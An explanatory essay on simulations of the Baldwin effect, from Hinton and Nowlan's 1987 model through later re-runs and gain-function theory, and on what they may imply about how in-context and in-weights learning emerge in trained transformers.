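# What simulations of the Baldwin effect imply about how in-context learning emerges in trained models

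## Learning within a lifetime and selection across lifetimes

The Baldwin effect is a proposed way for learning to influence evolution. Animals that can learn a useful behaviour are more likely to survive and reproduce, and over many generations natural selection may turn that behaviour into an instinct, even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed the idea in 1896. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan published a computer simulation of it in 1987, and others followed. In these simulations, each individual learns during its own life, within a slower process of selection that changes the population over generations.

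Training a neural network can similarly produce a fast learning process inside a slow one. Training slowly changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A large language model can then learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further changes to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The ability emerges during training, sometimes abruptly, without anyone programming it in. Simulations of the Baldwin effect may help explain when and how it emerges, if their findings about selection also hold for training.

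### Baldwin's proposal and its two parts

In *A New Factor in Evolution*, Baldwin (1896) sorted the changes organisms undergo during their lives by cause: physical influences such as temperature, the organism's own spontaneous activity, and intelligence, which for him included imitation and learning from pleasure and pain. Biologists now call the capacity for such changes phenotypic plasticity, the ability of one genotype (an organism's genetic constitution) to produce different traits in response to its surroundings. Learning is one form of it, and Turney's *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* mentions tanning and calluses as others.

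Baldwin argued that when conditions change, the individuals that can adjust survive and the rest die. Selection therefore preserves the inborn variations that made the adjustment possible, and the next generation varies around those. Some descendants are born with part of the new behaviour and learn the rest. Given enough time, further variation may complete the inborn part, so that the whole behaviour is present from birth. Baldwin imagined animals that held objects with thumb and fingers on the same side until a few discovered how to grasp with the thumb opposed. If all the young that failed to do this died, the survivors' offspring would be clever or imitative enough to learn it too, and the instinct "might be waited for indefinitely by the species".

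The palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn and the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan independently proposed the same idea in the same year, as Radick recounts in *The Baldwin Effect and the Potentialities for Thoughtful Darwinism around 1900*. Baldwin called it "organic selection". The present name dates from 1953, when the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson divided the process into three steps. Individuals acquire useful modifications that are not hereditary, genetic variants with similar results occur in the population, and selection then spreads those variants. Simpson concluded that the effect is possible and may have happened, but has no major implications for evolutionary theory. Paul Griffiths cites this verdict in *Beyond the Baldwin Effect* and thinks it is probably right.

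Later writers have used the term "Baldwin effect" loosely, and some definitions quoted in *How learning can change the course of evolution* would count any significant influence of learning on evolution. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) adopt a more useful definition in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, which has two transitions. First, selection favours the ability to learn. Later, genes come to supply the trait that individuals previously learned. A population can go through the first transition without ever reaching the second.

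Biologists picture the first transition on a fitness landscape, a map that gives each possible genotype a height according to its reproductive success. If a single rare genotype does well and all others do equally badly, the landscape is a plain with one spike, and selection has no slope to climb. Learning changes this, because an individual can try out traits close to the ones its genes specify. In Turney's approximation, its fitness becomes the best fitness within its reach:

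$$F(g) \approx \max_{g' \in N(g)} f(g')$$

Here $f(g)$ is the fitness of an individual with genotype $g$ that cannot learn, and $N(g)$ is the set of genotypes whose traits a learner with genotype $g$ can acquire. Learning widens the spike, so a population is more likely to have some members on it. The approximation assumes that similar genotypes produce similar traits.

Under the same formula, every genotype within reach of the peak now has the same fitness, so selection doesn't favor individuals born with the trait over those that learn it. The second transition therefore depends on the drawbacks of learning. Turney lists several: learning takes time and energy, leaves the learner vulnerable in the meantime, and fails if the right experience never comes along. An animal that avoids snakes by instinct, for example, doesn't risk being bitten while it learns to avoid them. The environment also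 has to stay stable, or an instinct will be out of date before it can spread. Santos and colleagues quote the biologist John Maynard Smith, who expected learned traits to become innate "in a fixed environment, when the best thing to learn remains constant".

Baldwin recognized that learning might remove the pressure to evolve an instinct, since it keeps alive individuals that lack one. He argued that imitation does not provide everything a special instinct does, so the instinct keeps some selective value. He did not have the numbers to determine whether that advantage is large enough for the instinct to evolve.

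The outcome superficially resembles Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired. Turney illustrates the difference with an animal that stretches its neck to reach high leaves. In Lamarck's theory, stretching lengthens the necks of its young. In Baldwin's, the young inherit the ability to stretch, which keeps the lineage fed until some members happen to be born with longer necks. Lamarckian inheritance requires a way to convert an acquired trait back into genes that would produce it. Turney considers this biologically implausible, and usually infeasible in computing as well. In one of his own programs, the genotype was a string of bits that set the bias of an algorithm for learning decision trees from data. Computing the tree from the bits was easy, but no known method recovered the bits from the tree. Where a programmer can do the reverse conversion,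 a simulation may use either kind of inheritance, so it matters whether offspring start from their parents' genes or from the state their parents reached by learning.

### Waddington's flies

In a famous laboratory experiment, an acquired trait became innate without any learning. Waddington (1953), in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, kept fruit fly pupae at 40 °C for four hours. About 34 percent of the first batch developed wings with a cross-vein that was broken or missing, which no fly of the same stock did without the heat. Waddington bred only from the flies that had reacted, and heated their offspring too. By the twentieth generation, almost 98 percent reacted. Selection explains only part of this rise, because he timed the heat more precisely from the fifth generation on, and the response went up at once even in a second line that he was breeding for normal wings.

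In each generation Waddington also raised some flies of the selected line without heat. All of them had normal wings for thirteen generations, but a few crossveinless flies appeared in the fourteenth, and by the sixteenth they made up one or two percent. He bred from these and obtained lines in which 67 to 95 percent of the flies showed the trait at the ordinary temperature of 25 °C. He called this process genetic assimilation, in which a trait that a stimulus or learning used to produce comes to develop without it.

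In *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025) repeated this type of experiment with a different trait, extra wing veins, and sequenced the flies' genomes. Selection had acted mainly on gene variants already present in the ancestral population, and the results gave little support to the idea that heat had created the decisive changes. Lines that the team selected for extra veins without heat also evolved the trait, so the heat-induced response wasn't necessary in this case.

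Santos and colleagues warn against equating genetic assimilation with the Baldwin effect, and Waddington's experiment gives one reason. Waddington chose which flies would breed, and the missing vein he selected for did not help them survive. His result makes Baldwin's second transition genetically plausible, but it is not evidence that learning helps a population find a good trait in the first place.

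### Two loops in a neural network

Both the simulations and neural network training have an outer loop, the slow process that shapes a learner, and an inner loop, the fast learning within one lifetime, episode or prompt. In the simulations, the outer loop is usually selection over generations. In a neural network, it is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the network's error. Meta-learning means training a system across many tasks so that it learns new tasks faster or better. Singh (2025), in *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*, notes that some forms of meta-learning use rapid weight changes for the inner loop, while in others the inner loop runs in the network's activations, the temporary values it computes while processing an input.

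Suppose a network receives a picture of a heron with the label 0, a picture of a kettle with the label 1, and then another heron without a label. The right answer is 0. In the next sequence, the heron is labeled 1 and the kettle 0, so the right answer for the heron is 1. Singh describes a training design like this, which shuffles the labels between sequences but keeps them consistent within each one. The weights can usefully store a procedure for finding the earlier picture that matches and copying its label. Storing "heron means 0" doesn't help, because it is wrong half the time.

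If the labels stay the same throughout training, the network can solve the task in two ways. It can use in-context learning (ICL), which adapts to a task from examples in the input without changing the weights, and keep copying from the prompt. Or it can use in-weights learning (IWL), which stores the answer to a task in the weights during training, and memorise that herons are 0. Singh's example of IWL is a language model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The network's answer is $f_\theta(P, x)$, where $\theta$ is the weights, $P$ is the labelled examples in the prompt and $x$ is the new picture. If $\theta$ and $x$ are fixed, swapping the labels in $P$ changes the answer under ICL but not under IWL, where the answer changes only if training changes $\theta$. Testing a trained network on a prompt with swapped labels therefore shows which strategy it is using, even if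 both gave the right answer throughout training.

Shuffled labels force a network to learn from its prompt, but language models acquired this ability through training that rewarded them only for predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in internet text. In 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues reported that a large model trained this way could learn new tasks from examples in its prompt. These models were transformers, networks that use attention to draw information from earlier parts of the input. Much of the research on how in-context learning arises in transformers concerns induction heads, attention circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again.

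The comparison with biology usually treats the weights as the genotype, in-context learning as plasticity and in-weights learning as the evolution of innate traits. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) set out this comparison in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*. Their example of plasticity is the water flea *Daphnia*, which grows a protective helmet and a tail spine only if it detects chemicals from predators. One genotype can produce either body, much as one set of weights can produce different answers to different prompts. Ku and colleagues see a parallel to genetic assimilation when a network relies on its prompt early in training and on its weights later.

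This mapping is a proposal to be tested. Ku and colleagues tested parts of it, but they don't claim that the mechanisms are equivalent, and they leave open whether early ICL helps a network acquire in-weights solutions, which would be the nearest counterpart to the Baldwin effect itself. One mismatch is that selection compares many genotypes by their success, whereas gradient descent revises a single set of weights using the slope of the error. Another is that Hinton and Nowlan gave their simulated organisms the ability to learn from the outset, while a network starts training without ICL and has to acquire it. Simulations in which selection has to build the learning procedure are therefore the closer comparison for the emergence of ICL.

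### Three senses of sudden emergence

People who describe an ability as emerging suddenly may mean any of three things.

A jump in time is a long plateau followed by a fast rise in ability during one training run or one evolutionary run. How sharp it looks depends partly on how often researchers measure ability. Baldwin made a similar point about fossils. He thought organic selection could help explain why new types seem to appear abruptly in the record, and added that palaeontologists compare widely separated periods, with many generations lost in between. How sharp a jump looks also depends on what researchers measure. Waddington suggested that the crossveinless wing appeared only when the combined effect of many genes passed a threshold. If so, gene frequencies could change steadily for a dozen generations while every unheated fly still looked normal.

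A threshold in task settings is a point where slightly changing a property of the tasks, such as how long the heron keeps its label, sharply changes the final strategy. Finding one means comparing many finished runs, each with a different setting.

A split across runs occurs when identical settings lead to different strategies depending on the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the starting weights. Evolutionary runs can also split. Santos and colleagues ran 100 simulations with the same settings, and in 14 of them the best genotype reached fixation, meaning that every member of the population carried it.

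These patterns can occur separately. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied language models of several sizes, with ten seeds for each size. In one task, the model saw the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, and had to continue the repeated sequence by predicting 9. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, with most copies of the model saved 1,000 steps apart. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned the task. At 160 million and 410 million weights all ten seeds learned it, though at different times. The larger models therefore show a jump in time without a split in the final result. Ku and colleagues found a threshold without a jump. In their picture-labelling task, the final preference for ICL fell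 sharply as the labels approached complete stability, but within a run with fully stable labels the network moved gradually from ICL to IWL.

A split between training runs can also look like a threshold. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) re-randomised the last layers of a small language model 80 times and retrained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. With 5 percent questions, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10 percent, the copies fell into two groups, one still near zero and the other at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 scored around the guessing level or better. Someone who trained only one copy per mix would see a sudden jump in score, and chance would affect where it appeared. The two groups remained visible when Zhao and colleagues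 replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them.

A jump over time in a simulation is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a threshold or a split. Which of the three do simulations of learning and selection lead us to expect, and which appear when gradient descent is the outer loop and the prompt is the lifetime?

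## Hinton and Nowlan's 1987 simulation and its re-runs

Baldwin had no numbers to support his argument. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) built a model simple enough to provide some. They knew of no earlier simulation that had measured the size of the effect, and they deliberately chose an extreme and unrealistic case in which the probabilities are easy to work out. Other researchers have since rerun the model many times and disagree about what it demonstrates.

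### The model

Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each connection. Each gene has one of three alleles. Allele 1 puts the connection in, allele 0 leaves it out, and allele ? puts in a switch that the organism can open or close during its life. The network helps the organism only if all 20 connections are set in one particular way. Later authors usually assume, without affecting the results, that this good network has every connection present, so 1 is always the right allele and 0 the wrong one.

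The connections can be set in $2^{20}$ ways, or 1,048,576. A network with 19 correct settings is as useless as one with none, so selection gets no hint that it is close. Hinton and Nowlan compared the good network to a needle in a haystack. The simulation then runs as follows:

1. The program creates 1,000 organisms and fills in their genes at random, with probability 0.25 for a 1, 0.25 for a 0 and 0.5 for a question mark. An average organism starts with five right alleles, five wrong ones and ten question marks.
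2. Each organism makes up to 1,000 guesses. In every guess it sets all its switches at random. If it hits on the good network, it keeps those settings and stops guessing.
3. The program works out each organism's fitness. Success on guess number $i$ gives a fitness of $1 + 19 \times (1000 - i)/1000$, so early success pays more. An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with all 20 right alleles has a fitness of 20.
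4. The program makes 1,000 matings to produce the next generation, and picks parents with probability proportional to their fitness. The offspring takes its genes from one parent up to a random point and from the other parent after it, a process called crossover.

Offspring inherit their parents' alleles, including the question marks, but not the switch settings their parents found. The original simulation had no mutation, so an allele that disappeared from one position in the whole population couldn't come back.

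### How learning reshapes the landscape

A single 0 ruins an organism's chances, because no switch can correct it. An organism that has only 1s and question marks can succeed, and its prospects depend on the number of question marks, $Q$. Each guess sets all of them correctly with probability $2^{-Q}$. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, used this to derive the organism's expected fitness:

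$$F(Q) = 20 - 19 \times \frac{1 - (1 - 2^{-Q})^{1000}}{1000 \times 2^{-Q}}$$

The fraction is the average share of the 1,000 guesses that the organism uses. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, calculated the expected fitness for every number of question marks from 0 to 20. The table gives some of these values, along with the chance of success.

| Question marks | Guesses needed on average, if unlimited | Chance of success within 1,000 guesses | Expected fitness |
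|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% | 1.29 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% | 7.87 |
| 8 | 256 | 98% | 15.23 |
| 5 | 32 | nearly 100% | 19.39 |
| 2 | 4 | nearly 100% | 19.92 |
| 0 | none | born with the network | 20 |

Without learning, the fitness landscape has a single spike at the correct genotype. Learning turns the spike into a hill. Fitness begins to rise at about 14 question marks and is almost at its maximum by 5, as the number of question marks falls. Hinton and Nowlan compared this search to looking for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close.

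The table shows why wrong alleles vanish quickly. An organism with one 0, nine question marks and ten 1s has a fitness of 1, whatever it guesses. Replacing the 0 with a question mark would raise its expected fitness to 7.9, and replacing it with a 1 would raise it to 11.6, which would multiply its expected number of offspring by about eight or twelve, respectively.

Selection against question marks is much weaker near the fitness peak. An organism with two of them has an expected fitness of 19.92, and replacing one with a 1 raises this by only 0.2 percent, to 19.96. Hinton and Nowlan noticed the same weak selection in their own run. A few guesses are almost always enough to set a few switches, so there is little pressure to make the last connections innate.

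### A standstill and then a jump

Few organisms in the first generation can benefit from learning. The chance that all 20 genes avoid allele 0 is $(3/4)^{20}$, or about 0.3 percent, so only about three of the first 1,000 organisms can succeed. These have 13 question marks on average, because question marks are twice as common as 1s. An organism with 13 has an expected fitness of only 2.1. Harvey calculated a 57 percent chance that no organism in the first generation finds the good network.

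In Belew's re-run, allele frequencies barely changed at first, even though a few organisms were already succeeding in each generation. Their mates carried about five 0s (wrong alleles) each, so most of their offspring inherited at least one. If the mate is a random member of the starting population, each gene it contributes has a 3/4 chance of not being a 0. Averaged over all crossover points, the offspring has about a 16 percent chance of inheriting no 0s. The successful organisms still had more offspring than the rest, so 1s and question marks slowly became more common.

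Eventually two successful organisms mated and had offspring that could also succeed. Belew calls this "ignition", and it transformed the population within a few generations. Wrong alleles disappeared first, while the share of question marks stayed about the same and average fitness rose only a little. Then 1s began to replace question marks, and fitness rose steeply. Change almost stopped when about 30 percent of alleles were question marks and 70 percent were 1s.

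Harvey saw highly successful organisms appear around generations 5 to 15. Because they had nearly 20 times the fitness of the others, they multiplied almost exponentially. When he reduced the reward so that fitness ranged from 1 to 2 instead of 1 to 20, the jump came much later, at perhaps generation 50, but was about as sharp.

Belew repeated the simulation with five random seeds. The runs began and ended similarly, but the jump started in different generations. When he raised the starting share of 0s to 31 percent, 1s slowly replaced them during a longer preliminary period, and then the population jumped as before. Chance and the starting population affected when the jump happened, but the population learned to build the good network with every seed.

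### Why the question marks stay

In the re-runs, wrong alleles disappear and some question marks remain, but the percentage that remains varies. Hinton and Nowlan's graph levels off at about 45 percent question marks, Belew's at about 30 percent, and Harvey's runs ended with between 6 and 20 percent. Harvey could not explain the original 45 percent, and suggested that it came from a quirk in the program or from a graph drawn by hand as a rough illustration. Programming details can affect the results of this model. Belew's program stored each allele as two bits and allowed crossover between them, which could create new alleles. In one run he started with no 0s, and by the second generation they made up almost 8 percent of the alleles.

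Belew thought that the frequency of question marks was still falling toward zero, but extremely slowly. Harvey showed that genetic drift keeps it from ever reaching zero in most runs. Drift is the random change in allele frequencies that occurs because chance affects which organisms reproduce. If 30 percent of the population has a question mark at some position, the share in the next generation might be 29 or 32 percent even without selection. These changes accumulate until the question mark either disappears from that position or is the only allele left there. Without selection, the probability that it becomes the only allele equals its current share.

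Selection can prevent this if it is strong enough for the population's size. If $N$ is the number of organisms and $s$ is the relative advantage of the better allele, drift dominates when $2sN$ is well below 1, and selection usually wins when it is well above 1. Replacing an organism's last question mark with a 1 gives an $s$ of 0.0019 and a $2sN$ of 3.8. Going from four question marks to three gives a $2sN$ of 15.4. Selection should therefore usually remove the fourth question mark, but one of Harvey's runs ended with question marks fixed at four positions.

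Harvey's explanation is that these alleles had spread during the jump by "hitch-hiking". The first highly successful organism has question marks at some positions by chance. Harvey marked this organism's genes and found that they typically made up at least half of the gene pool within ten generations. Its question marks spread along with its 1s, and at some positions they came close to fixation before the weak selection against them could have much effect. Drift could then fix them there. The burst of selection that eliminated the wrong alleles therefore also helped to make some of the learning permanent.

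Harvey ran the simulation 20 times for 500 generations. In 19 of the runs, at least one position ended up with a question mark in every organism. Without mutation, those populations could never reach the fully innate network.

Evolution also slows near the end in a model without learning. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, replaced the guessing with cooperation among 1,024 organisms, whose genes could only be 1 or 0. The program repeatedly sorted them into groups of four, and a group succeeded if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had a 1. The average number of 1s per organism rose quickly to 16 and then slowly toward 20. At 16, a random group already succeeds with probability 0.97, so further 1s bring little benefit. Houghton then changed the rules so that if a group had any members with all 20 right genes, only those members reproduced, and the average rose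 rapidly to 20. Partial solutions can gain value from cooperation as well as from learning, and in both models selection weakens once learning or cooperation works well enough.

### Selection without learning

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They thought the correct genotype would be hard to keep as well as to find, because sexual reproduction would break it up. They estimated that an organism with all 20 correct alleles would leave, on average, fewer than one equally good offspring. The biologist John Maynard Smith (1987) agreed in *When learning guides evolution*. He argued that in a population of 1,000 with half the alleles right and half wrong, the correct genotype would appear about once in 1,000 generations, and mating would then destroy it.

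Santos and colleagues showed that this last step is wrong. Suppose an organism with 20 right alleles mates with a random one, and half of the population's alleles are right. If the mate contributes one gene, the offspring is fully correct with probability 1/2. If it contributes two, the probability is 1/4, and so on. Crossover is equally likely at any of the 19 possible points, so the average probability is

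$$\rho = \frac{1}{19}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots + \frac{1}{2^{19}}\right) \approx \frac{1}{19}$$

With a fitness of 20, the organism would have about 20 offspring if it were always chosen as the first parent, and the expected number with the correct genotype would be $20/19$, or slightly more than one. It can also be chosen as the second parent, which raises that number to about two. The genotype should therefore spread exponentially once it appears.

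The 14 fixations in 100 runs mentioned earlier came from simulations without learning that lasted 150 generations. Santos and colleagues estimated the probability of fixation at 0.172 from many more runs with no time limit. The successful runs took 174 generations on average, with wide variation. In the others, a wrong allele usually took over one of the 20 positions through drift before the correct genotype could arise. A larger population avoids this problem because drift is weaker and more organisms produce more new combinations. With about 10,000 organisms, fixation was almost certain. Santos and colleagues also tried a more general form of recombination that could switch between parents after any gene, and still saw fixation in 12 of 100 runs.

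Santos and colleagues, Fontanari among them, also corrected an earlier result about populations that reproduce asexually. Fontanari and Meir had concluded in 1990, in *The Effect of Learning on the Evolution of Asexual Populations*, that learning had a "drastic effect" in these populations too. Their calculation followed the overall frequency of right alleles, which amounts to reshuffling the genes in every generation. Reshuffling breaks up good combinations, whereas asexual parents pass them on intact. By that calculation, a population that starts with 25 percent right alleles and can't learn needs about 520 million generations to become almost entirely correct. When Santos and colleagues tracked whole genotypes, they got 15 generations. Both figures assume an infinite population, which contains some copies of the correct genotype from the beginning, whereas a population of 1,000 would first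 have to produce one.

Santos and colleagues also compared the amount of searching with and without learning. With learning, 1,000 organisms make up to 1,000 guesses each, or up to a million per generation, which is about the number of possible networks. Without learning, but with half the alleles correct at the start, a population of 100,000 organisms reached fixation in 28 generations on average. Santos and colleagues concluded that producing one more organism was worth about ten guesses, whereas Hinton and Nowlan had claimed that a guess could be almost as useful to evolution as a new organism. Learning can still be advantageous at that ratio, because making a guess takes far less time and energy than producing an organism.

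### The starting frequencies decide the matter

In the 2015 simulations, half of the alleles in the population without learning were correct at the start, compared with a quarter in Hinton and Nowlan's model. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, returned to the original frequencies and ran the simulation until every organism had the same genotype, or until a 0 or a question mark had become universal at some position, making the correct genotype impossible. They repeated this at least 100,000 times for each setting.

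| Population of 1,000 | Right alleles at the start | Probability that the correct genotype reaches fixation | Average generations when it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning (Santos and colleagues) | 50% | 0.172 | 174 |
| No learning (Fontanari and Santos) | 25% | about 0.0000001 | not given |
| Up to 1,000 guesses (Fontanari and Santos) | 25% | 0.167 | 2,026 |

The starting frequency matters so much because it applies to 20 genes at once. If half the alleles are right, a random organism has all 20 correct with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, about one in a million. If a quarter are right, the probability is $(1/4)^{20}$, about one in a trillion. A population of 1,000 would need around a thousand generations to produce such an organism by chance in the first case and around a billion in the second, and drift fixes wrong alleles long before a billion generations have passed.

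Fontanari and Santos extrapolated the figure of one in 10 million. They simulated populations without learning that started with more than 34 percent right alleles, fitted a curve to the results, and extended it down to 25 percent:

$$P = 2^{\,17.6 - 10.2/p}$$

Here $p$ is the starting share of right alleles and $P$ is the probability of fixation. The curve gives about 14 percent at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.4 percent at $p = 0.4$. The exact value at $p = 0.25$ is less certain, but it would have to be off by a factor of a million to change the conclusion. At the other end of the range, when nearly all alleles start as 1s or 0s and question marks are rare, a population that can learn is less likely to fix the correct genotype than one that can't.

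How much learning helps depends on how the population without learning starts. If its question marks count as connections that don't work, only a quarter of its alleles are right, and learning improves the odds of finding the right combination about a million times. If each question mark instead becomes a fixed 1 or 0 at random, half of its alleles are right. Learning then doesn't improve the odds, and the population without learning finds the right combination more than ten times faster. The model therefore supports the claim that learning helps enormously when the right alleles are too rare for a population of that size to combine them by chance.

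Fontanari and Santos also criticised Hinton and Nowlan's evidence. The original graph covered the three allele frequencies for about 50 generations. The 0s disappeared while many question marks remained, which shows the first of the two transitions in the Baldwin effect but not the second. Fontanari and Santos produced a similar graph from a run in which a question mark became fixed at one position in generation 91, so the correct genotype could never spread to the whole population. The early generations of a single run can't distinguish such a failure from a success. Two years earlier, they and Szathmáry had credited the 1987 simulation with showing the Baldwin effect.

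Under their strict standard, a single remaining question mark counts as failure. In Harvey's runs, the share of right alleles rose from 25 percent to between 80 and 94 percent, so most of the network did become innate. Under the stricter standard, about five out of six populations fail even with learning, and the successful ones take about 2,000 generations, long after the jump that made the simulation famous. Nearly everything a population needs for the good network may be in place within a few dozen generations, but chance determines whether the last learned parts ever become innate, so runs with identical settings can end differently.

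### How much learning helps most

Belew suspected that Hinton and Nowlan had chosen their numbers carefully, as did Santos and colleagues. An average organism starts with ten question marks, which can be set in 1,024 ways, and it gets 1,000 guesses. Fontanari and Santos replied that 1,000 is far too many for the learned network to become fully innate. They found that the best number of guesses for this grows with the number of genes, $L$, roughly as $2^{0.4L}$, which is about 256 for 20 genes.

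Learning has to succeed often enough to give partly correct genotypes an advantage, but use enough guesses that being born with the network is better still. With 1,000 guesses, going from five question marks to four improves expected fitness by 1.6 percent. With 256 guesses, the same formula gives almost 7 percent, because each guess is a larger share of the total. Below the best number of guesses, however, too few organisms succeed for learning to help selection find the good network. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, found a similar effect in networks that learned to recognise patterns. Their genes evolved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning, and slowly with none or too much.

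Evolution would not necessarily produce the best amount of learning. Fontanari and Santos added a gene that set each organism's maximum number of guesses, starting with random values from 1 to 2,000. In runs where the correct network became innate, the surviving values tended to be large. Fitness rises with the share of guesses left over, so of two organisms that succeed on the same guess, the one with the higher limit has more offspring. Selection among individuals therefore favours high limits, which reduce the fitness lost with each guess and weaken the pressure to replace learning with innate connections.

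### Assumptions built into the model

Hinton and Nowlan wrote the learning procedure into the program. Any organism with question marks sets those switches at random, recognises the good network if it finds it, and keeps the settings. No gene affects how it does this. Selection can change how many connections an organism learns and, in Fontanari and Santos's version, how many guesses it may make, but it can't give organisms the ability to guess or turn random guessing into a better method. In a footnote, Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged that the ability to recognise success "must precede the Baldwin effect". They also argued that a more sophisticated learning procedure would make the effect stronger, but that argument is about how learning affects selection once organisms can already learn.

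The simulation doesn't show how learning arises, because its learning procedure is built in. Its jump occurs when genotypes that make this procedure successful spread rapidly. The simulation therefore doesn't directly explain a sudden rise in in-context learning, which a network has to acquire, and plateaus in gradient training need a separate explanation. The closer parallel is with the possible later replacement of in-context learning by in-weights learning. If the same logic applied there, the replacement would be slow or incomplete wherever learning from the prompt carried almost no penalty.

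The simulation also assumes a fitness landscape with a single spike. Santos and colleagues doubted that such a landscape is ever relevant to real evolution, and Hinton and Nowlan themselves called their example extreme. Hinton and Nowlan concluded that the Baldwin effect matters to biologists who suspect that the landscape would be hard to search without learning, and is "of little interest" to those who think it already has suitable hills for evolution to climb. On a landscape that already slopes toward the peak, learning can slow selection.

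## Models in which learning slows selection

Suppose one bird hatches able to open a certain kind of seed, while another has to learn how. If both become equally good at it and learning takes little time or energy, they will raise the same number of chicks, and selection will not favour the first bird's genes. Mayley (1997), in *Guiding or Hiding*, called this the hiding effect, because learning hides genetic differences from selection. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning instead guides selection by giving some organisms an advantage that their genes alone would not provide.

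In an earlier paper, Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, described the pressure that remains once everyone can learn a behaviour. If an individual is born with behaviour $I$ and learns the better behaviour $J$, its fitness is

$$F = f(J) - C(I, J)$$

where $f(J)$ is the fitness of an individual born with $J$, and $C(I, J)$ is the cost of getting from $I$ to $J$. When the whole population can learn $J$, individuals differ only in this cost. Selection can then make the behaviour innate only if the genotypes along the way need less and less learning. Many simulations test individuals only after they have finished learning, which removes the costs of wasted time and early mistakes. In those simulations, all genotypes that reach $J$ have the same fitness.

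Ancel (2000), in *Undermining the Baldwin expediting effect*, questioned whether plasticity generally speeds up evolution. Models that show a speed-up give one phenotype (an organism's traits) a high fitness and all others the same low fitness. In two kinds of model, Ancel found that plasticity's effect on the rate of evolution depends strongly on the fitness function and the population's starting point. Even where plasticity sped up evolution, it did not necessarily raise fitness, so the speed-up can't explain why plasticity evolved.

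### The gain function

Paenke, Sendhoff and Kawecki (2007), in *Influence of plasticity and learning on evolution under directional selection*, proposed a general rule for predicting whether learning speeds or slows selection. Selection depends on relative fitness, so a genotype with a fitness of 2 has the same advantage over one with a fitness of 1 as a genotype with a fitness of 20 has over one with a fitness of 10. The slope of the logarithm of fitness therefore measures how strongly selection acts on a genetic value $x$, such as an inherited preference or body size.

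In a later version of the theory, Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, defined the gain function as fitness with learning divided by fitness without it:

$$g(x) = \frac{f_L(x)}{f(x)}$$

Taking logarithms and then slopes gives

$$\frac{d}{dx}\ln f_L(x) = \frac{d}{dx}\ln f(x) + \frac{d}{dx}\ln g(x)$$

Learning adds the slope of $\ln g$ to the existing slope. If the proportional benefit of learning grows towards the optimum, the combined slope is steeper and selection is faster; if the benefit shrinks, selection is slower. Paenke and colleagues proved that this rule gives the right direction for the expected change in a finite population's average genotype over one generation. The proof assumes that reproduction is proportional to fitness, and that fitness and gain each either rise or fall steadily across the genotypes present.

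*On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure* (Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff, 2006) points out that learning slows selection when it adds the same amount to every genotype's fitness. If two genotypes have fitnesses of 1 and 2, the better one leaves twice as many offspring. If learning adds 1 to both, the fitnesses become 2 and 3, and the better one leaves only 1.5 times as many.

### Halving the distance to the optimum

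Suppose that log fitness is $-x^2/2$, where $x$ is the distance from the optimum. Fitness is then 1 at the optimum and falls away smoothly on both sides. Without learning, the slope of log fitness at distance $x$ has size $x$. If each individual learns its way across half the distance, it ends up at $x/2$, and its log fitness is

$$-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{2}\right)^2 = -\frac{x^2}{8}$$

The slope now has size $x/4$, so selection on the genes is a quarter as strong. It is halved once because individuals end up closer to the optimum, where fitness changes less steeply with the trait, and halved again because a genetic improvement of one unit now improves the final trait by only half a unit.

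| Genetic distance from the optimum | Fitness without learning | Fitness with learning | Gain | Selection without learning | Selection with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.325 | 29.2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.607 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.882 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Learning helps every genotype that is not already at the optimum, but it helps the worst genotypes most. If the genetic values in the population have a constant variance of 0.01, the average distance from the optimum takes about 70 generations to halve without learning and about 278 with it. If both populations start at the same average distance, the learners are fitter for about the first 90 generations. The population without learning then overtakes them because its genes have improved faster.

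The biologist Daniel Papaj built a model of this kind in 1994, in which insects adapt to a new host plant. Each insect has an innate response between 0 and 1, with 1 the best, and moves towards 1 as it learns. Its fitness depends on its average response over its life. Paenke and colleagues showed that, however much the insects learn, learning raises fitness by a smaller proportion in those born closer to the best response. With a learning rate of 0.06 and 100 trials, learning cuts the average distance from the best response to about a sixth. An insect born at 0.8 then has less than 2 percent more fitness than one born at 0.2, compared with 2.7 times as much if neither learns.

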